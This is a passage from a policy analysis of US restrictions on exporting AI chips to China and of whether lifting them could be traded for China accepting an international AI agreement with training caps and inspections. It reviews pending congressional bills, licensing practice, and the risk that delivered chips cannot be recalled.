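Brian Mast, the House chairman who had held out over repealing the Syria sanctions, published the licence records to support the case against the sales. He stressed that BIS had approved chips for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, and that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries. The first charge is weaker than it sounds, because the Pentagon listed some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. The second would be more serious if investigators confirmed it, since a licence is no safeguard if an intermediary diverts the chips.

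BIS has also struggled to explain how it treats chips that China got without a licence. In July Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, asked why guidance issued on 31 May seemed to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler answered that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves, which Huizenga called circular.

The disagreement is largely about how long the AI contest will last. If the next two or three years matter most, 880,000 chips are a lot to give a rival, and withholding them is worth any sales lost to Chinese chipmakers. If the contest lasts for decades, it matters more whose chips and software the world's second-largest economy runs on. Opponents of the sales can also fairly say that American safeguards have barely been tested, because Beijing kept most of the licensed chips away from the laboratories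 they worry about. That could change quickly if Chinese officials released the Hong Kong stockpile. No further shipment from the United States would be needed, and Washington's main remaining leverage would be the conditions on licences it has already granted.

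## Could chip and company restrictions be lifted in return for keeping an AI agreement?

Chinese companies were allowed to buy H200 chips without their government giving anything up, and Beijing kept most of the chips out. Under an AI agreement, the target would instead have to accept limits to get chips. Researchers have proposed several such agreements, but they have focused more on how to check the target's promises than on how the sender would keep its own.

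### Chips in return for limits

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement modelled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered to promote civilian nuclear technology while containing its dangers. Member states would regulate their most capable AI systems, share the benefits of AI among themselves, and keep chips from non-members. The benefits could include subsidised use of AI models, computing capacity for running them, and cash. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to the best hardware and software.

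O'Keefe sets no timetable for delivering any of this, but sees risks on both sides. Some governments in poorer countries think that similar nuclear programmes fell short of their promises, and a state might leave the agreement and keep the chips it had received. O'Keefe also leaves open whether China could join, but concedes that the scheme would be much weaker if China built its own chip supply outside it.

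*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes China from the start. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations (basic arithmetic steps) and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips. To attract other countries, the coalition could offer "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", and it could sanction those that refused to join. The United States and China would each mainly gain assurance that the other had stopped trying to build superintelligence.

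Other proposals use chips more as a threat than as a reward. Under *Keep the Future Human* (2023), signatories would restrict non-signatories' access to high-end hardware and could get technical help with their own AI systems. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on AI systems above a set amount of computing, along with emergency plans and a new international agency, but did not list chips among the treaty's main provisions.

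The US government has tried something similar once. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule encouraged "geopolitical swing states" to adopt American technology standards and protections in exchange for American chips. The Trump administration abandoned the scheme after about four months, so a government rewriting its security rules to qualify would have had only that long to do it.

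### One agreement, three promises

Suppose China agrees to train no model with more than 10^24 operations and admits inspectors to its large data centres. In return, an American president promises three things for five years: licences for 500,000 H200-class chips, the removal of five named Chinese laboratories from the Entity List, and no new listings of Chinese AI companies. The president signs without a vote in Congress. The training cap comes from Scher and colleagues, and the other terms are invented.

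The table uses the rules in force on 5 December 2026.

| Promise | Who must act | Who can block or reverse it | Time needed | What suppliers would probably do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip licences | BIS, for each application | The Commerce Department, by delay or a new rule | Weeks to many months | Wait for firm orders and Beijing's import permission |
| Removal of five laboratories | All the agencies on the review committee | Any one agency; later, a majority can relist | One month at best, years at worst | Resume ordinary sales slowly |
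| No new listings | Nobody, since the agencies only have to refrain | A majority of the committee, or another agency with its own list | Immediate, until the first listing | Change little |

Export licences look easiest to offer, since BIS already reviews H200 applications case by case. But the January 2026 rule also limits shipments to China to half of each chip's American sales. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, put the resulting ceiling at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, and BIS had already approved almost 880,000. To promise 500,000 more, Washington would have to change the rule or cancel unused approvals. If it instead counted chips it had already approved, China would be admitting inspectors in return for chips it had turned down when no inspections were required.

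The Commerce Department can also hold up a president's decision. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites sources who said that Trump had approved curbs on those sales three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held them up. That delay allowed chip sales to continue, but a secretary who disliked an AI agreement could hold up licences in the same way.

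Nvidia would also need time to supply China. It has told investors not to expect revenue from there (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), so it has presumably planned its production around other customers. The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could be delivered first, if Beijing let them in.

A president who had just signed the agreement would probably tell every agency to vote for taking the laboratories off the Entity List, and removal could then take a month, as it did for Arrow's Chinese unit. A later president could give the opposite instruction. Advanced chips would still need licences, because those rules cover every buyer in China, listed or not, so the laboratories would mainly get easier access to ordinary software, servers and parts. Suppliers who remembered AMEC's relisting might still be slow to sell to them.

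The promise of no new listings is the hardest to define. Nash (2026) reported in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that in November the Commerce Department restricted seven Asian firms while federal investigators looked into chips that might have been unlawfully rerouted. No administration would give up the power to do that. But once the agreement makes an exception for smuggling, American officials decide what counts as smuggling, and the review committee has reportedly already approved more than 100 Chinese companies for listing. China would notice a breach at once, since BIS has to publish each listing, but could do little except stop complying.

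### What Congress is about to put into law

Congress may soon make the licences much harder to promise. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled for the first time that he backed adding a set of chip bills to the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the bills' supporters needed, and that leaders expected to release the text within days. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century, so the bills have a good chance of becoming law. However, neither chamber had passed the final package, and Trump would have to sign it.

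| Bill | What it would do | Status on 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China | Passed the Senate in 2025; negotiators dropped it from that year's defence law |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block other licences | Due to join the defence bill |
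| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Due to join the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines | Due to join the defence bill |

GAIN AI failed after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the January rule on the H200 incorporated the bill's core principles, according to *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a copy of his statement on the local news site WBIW. Banks then turned to AI OVERWATCH, which has changed a lot in Congress.

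The House version borrows from the law on arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* describes a 30-day review in which Congress could stop an export by joint resolution. The committee approved the bill, which included a ban on Blackwell sales lasting at least two years, by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January (Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026)). The Senate text of 30 April, the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), banned the best chips with no end date and no waiver. BIS could change which chips the ban covered starting two years after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, but only if a majority of an interagency committee agreed and the change did not harm national security. The text did not let Congress block exports by resolution. By July the Senate's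 ban was limited to 18 months, and the version Faisal describes combines that limit with the 30-day window.

If Trump signed the package this month, the ban would last until at least June 2028. A president who promised Blackwell chips to China in 2027 as part of an agreement could not deliver any before then unless Congress changed the law. The ban in the April text had no end date, so a president who did not want to go back to Congress would have had to wait at least two years and then rely on BIS's power to change the thresholds. That would have been only slightly looser than the 1998 satellite law.

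Several clauses of the April text show how compliance with an AI agreement could fail to satisfy a statute:

- **The lead.** Before approving a sale, BIS would have to certify that it would not harm the American advantage in total installed computing power. If the United States had the equivalent of 20 million H200s and China 2 million (both figures invented), selling China 500,000 would cut the advantage from ten to one to eight to one. Someone who read the clause literally could hardly certify any large sale, however well China kept its training cap.
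- **The buyer's past.** BIS would have to certify mechanisms for ensuring that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence or surveillance. A laboratory can change what it does but not what it has done.
- **New chips.** The ban covered almost any capable data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026, even one weaker than the H200. By the end of a five-year agreement signed in 2027, China could buy only designs at least six years old, unless BIS had used its limited power to adjust the thresholds.
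- **Existing licences.** The text cancelled them all, and froze new ones until two weeks after Congress had received the AI strategy.

The final package may be milder. Banks's July summary lists certifications about American supply, factory capacity, remote access and existing controls on users, but omits the test of the lead and the cancelled licences.

Congress would rarely be able to block a chip shipment during the 30-day window, because it would usually need enough votes to override the president. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions to stop arms sales under the equivalent law, according to Khawam, and none has blocked a sale. Informal objections are more effective, because the State Department generally does not send Congress an arms sale while the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee objects. Khawam doubts that this practice would develop for chips, because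 the bill's purpose is to restrain an administration that disagrees with it. If it did develop, one senator could delay a shipment that China had already earned.

In the Congress that begins in January 2027, that senator could well be Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee and so next in line to chair it. Warren co-leads the Senate's AI OVERWATCH bill and supports the other two. When Trump met Xi Jinping in September, she and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer held a news conference to press Trump over the talks (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)). International Business Times' *Bipartisan Efforts To Restrict Chinese Access To Advanced AI Tech* (2026) and Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* both describe support for restrictions growing among Republicans as well as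 Democrats after the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive.

The new Congress is unlikely to loosen chip controls on its own initiative. Whether it would make an exception for an AI agreement is harder to predict. Democrats complained that Trump had traded the controls away in talks on other issues, and an agreement that included inspections would address part of that complaint. But the exception would need votes from members who had recently voted for the ban.

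### Would compliance remove the reason for the controls?

Supporters of the ban mostly don't see it as something China could get lifted by making concessions. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, argues that American chips "must never" power AI systems that support China's military. It cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. It also warns that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. These are arguments for keeping the chips from China, and a cap on training runs doesn't address them.

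The strength of the objection depends on which danger one has in mind. A verified cap on training directly addresses the worry that China will train the world's most capable model. Inspections might even work better than the present licence conditions. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, who found that those conditions face "significant verification challenges" because buyers can redirect chips once they are inside China. But a training cap does very little to stop the Chinese army from using finished models for planning or hacking. Inspectors would have to see what the models were doing, and no government is likely to allow that in its military.

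Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". An American government willing to do that would also have given up its main reason for withholding the chips, so its promise to supply them would be fairly believable. A government that capped only China's training and kept trying to stay ahead would still have a strong reason to find fault with China's compliance. China would be sensible to ask for a cap on American training before it put any value on the offer of chips.

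### Chips that cannot come back

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran, the country under sanctions, made the concessions that were hard to reverse. In a deal to lift chip restrictions, the United States would make them, because it could not take back chips it had handed over, while China could expel the inspectors overnight.

Chips that China earned by respecting the cap would let it break the cap very quickly. An H200's total processing performance of about 15,800 corresponds to some 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, because the measure multiplies speed by the number of bits. At half that speed, which Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, 500,000 of the chips would reach the cap of 10^24 operations in a little over an hour. In 47 days they would perform 10^27 operations, a thousand times the cap. Linking so many chips in one run is difficult, so the real times would be longer,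 though still short.

This is less alarming because China already makes chips. Khawam's figures imply that its factories would produce the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s in 2026, so a modest delivery would add little to what China could do after leaving the agreement. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, and their owners rely on the maker for software updates. This gives the sender some leverage after delivery, but it would be weak in the first months after a breach, when it would matter most.

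### Would China want them?

Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it might not want chip restrictions lifted. Khawam quotes two analysts who read the refusal as bargaining. McGuire called it "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", since Chinese companies are badly short of computing power. AJ Kourabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis thought China wanted both its own chips and the best available foreign ones in the meantime. Both spoke before March, and Beijing was still keeping most H200s in Hong Kong in November, which is a long time to hold out for better terms. However, several Chinese firms ordered millions of weaker Nvidia cards.

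If it was a tactic, Beijing was presumably waiting for Blackwell, which Congress means to ban. If it was industrial policy, the offer would have to help Chinese chipmakers, for example by including the Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines that the MATCH Act would restrict. The sender would lose more by giving up these machines than by giving up chips, because a machine goes on making chips for years.

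A country without a chip industry might find the bargain more attractive. The AI OVERWATCH ban would apply to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and any other arms-embargoed country that the State Department added, so a president could still promise chips to most other countries without asking Congress. O'Keefe mainly had those countries in mind for sharing benefits, and the Diffusion Rule was also aimed at them. But Washington worries more about other countries' training runs.

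### Making the promise easier to believe

**Conditions in the statute.** Congress could add a clause to the AI OVERWATCH Act that ended the ban for a country once inspectors had certified a year of compliance with a named agreement. Without such a clause, Khawam warns, a ban tends to survive through "legislative inertia" after the reasons for it have gone. Khawam would prefer that even the best chips go through notice and review, which would leave a president something to offer. But Congress can widen written conditions, as it did for Russia, or extend a law when it expires, as it did with the Caesar Act. An expiry date also reduces the leverage of the country imposing the ban. If the Blackwell ban might lapse in mid-2028 anyway, China could wait 18 months without admitting any inspectors.

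A bill that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced in August 2025 would require a joint resolution of Congress for every shipment of advanced chips to China, according to congress.wiki. Few governments would accept inspectors in return for relief that needed a new vote each time. A single vote at the start would be far better for the sanctioned country, provided that it changed the law. A resolution approving the 2015 Iran deal, for example, would not have repealed any sanctions. For chips, Congress would have to order BIS to issue licences for up to 500,000 chips for as long as inspectors certified compliance. A later president would then need a new statute or a declared emergency to stop the licences.

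The vote might fail, or members of Congress might attach something unrelated, as they did when they added the Magnitsky sanctions to the bill that lifted Jackson-Vanik trade restrictions on Russia. If the vote fails before the inspectors arrive, the target suffers little harm and learns early how far it can rely on the promise.

Washington could release chips in batches as inspection reports came in, which would limit its losses if China cheated early. But American politics could end the programme at any release, even if China had complied. If the chance of that were 10% each time, China would have about a 35% chance of receiving all the chips in a ten-batch programme.

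| Number of batches | Chips in each | Chips China can expect in all | Days for the first batch to perform 10^27 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500,000 | 450,000 | 47 |
| 4 | 125,000 | about 387,000 | 188 |
| 10 | 50,000 | about 293,000 | 469 |

With ten batches, the sender gets more than a year's protection at the start, but China can expect to receive only 59% of the chips it was promised. Automatic release would recover most of the shortfall. If each batch went out unless inspectors reported a violation, and the chance of political interruption fell to 2% per batch, ten batches would deliver about 448,000 chips, almost as many as one large delivery with a 10% chance of interruption. The April text of AI OVERWATCH would make this harder because it forbids general licences and requires a new notice to Congress for each licence.

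Secretary Kerry's assurances to the banks in 2016 failed partly because other agencies decided whom to fine. For chips, BIS and the Justice Department would have to make the promise themselves. They could agree in writing not to penalise a company that shipped under a licence and had no reason to suspect diversion, and to let it keep filling paid orders for, say, 90 days after its licence was revoked. Nvidia might then be willing to reserve production for China. However, chips would keep going to China for three months after it had broken the agreement, perhaps one more batch of 50,000.

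Chip tracking could make such an assurance safer to give, because a supplier could prove where its chips had gone. Faisal reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track processors for American audits, and the Chip Security Act would go further. But after the dispute over alleged back doors in the H20, Beijing would probably refuse tracking software that only Americans could examine, so the agreement's inspectors would have to check the data it collected.

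**Relief that can be withdrawn.** The United States could let Chinese laboratories rent chips in data centres abroad instead of shipping chips to them. O'Keefe's list of benefits includes similar reserved computing capacity. The operator could watch for oversized training runs and cut off a customer the same day, without having to recover any chips. A sanctioning government that hesitates to give up 500,000 chips might agree to this fairly easily.

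The target would have the opposite worry, because rented computing is as easy to end as Iran's oil licence was. A laboratory that moved its work abroad would also expose its models to a foreign operator. China would probably give up much less for rented computing than for chips on its own soil. A host country that both sides trusted could help if it owned the data centre and cut off service only when inspectors found a violation, but American export rules would still govern its supply of new chips.

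Renting remote access to chips could still be useful as a first form of relief while inspectors build up a record, with the chips themselves to follow. But BIS restricted renting in November, and the AI OVERWATCH Act now also contains language against remote access, so even this more limited relief might need its own exception from Congress.
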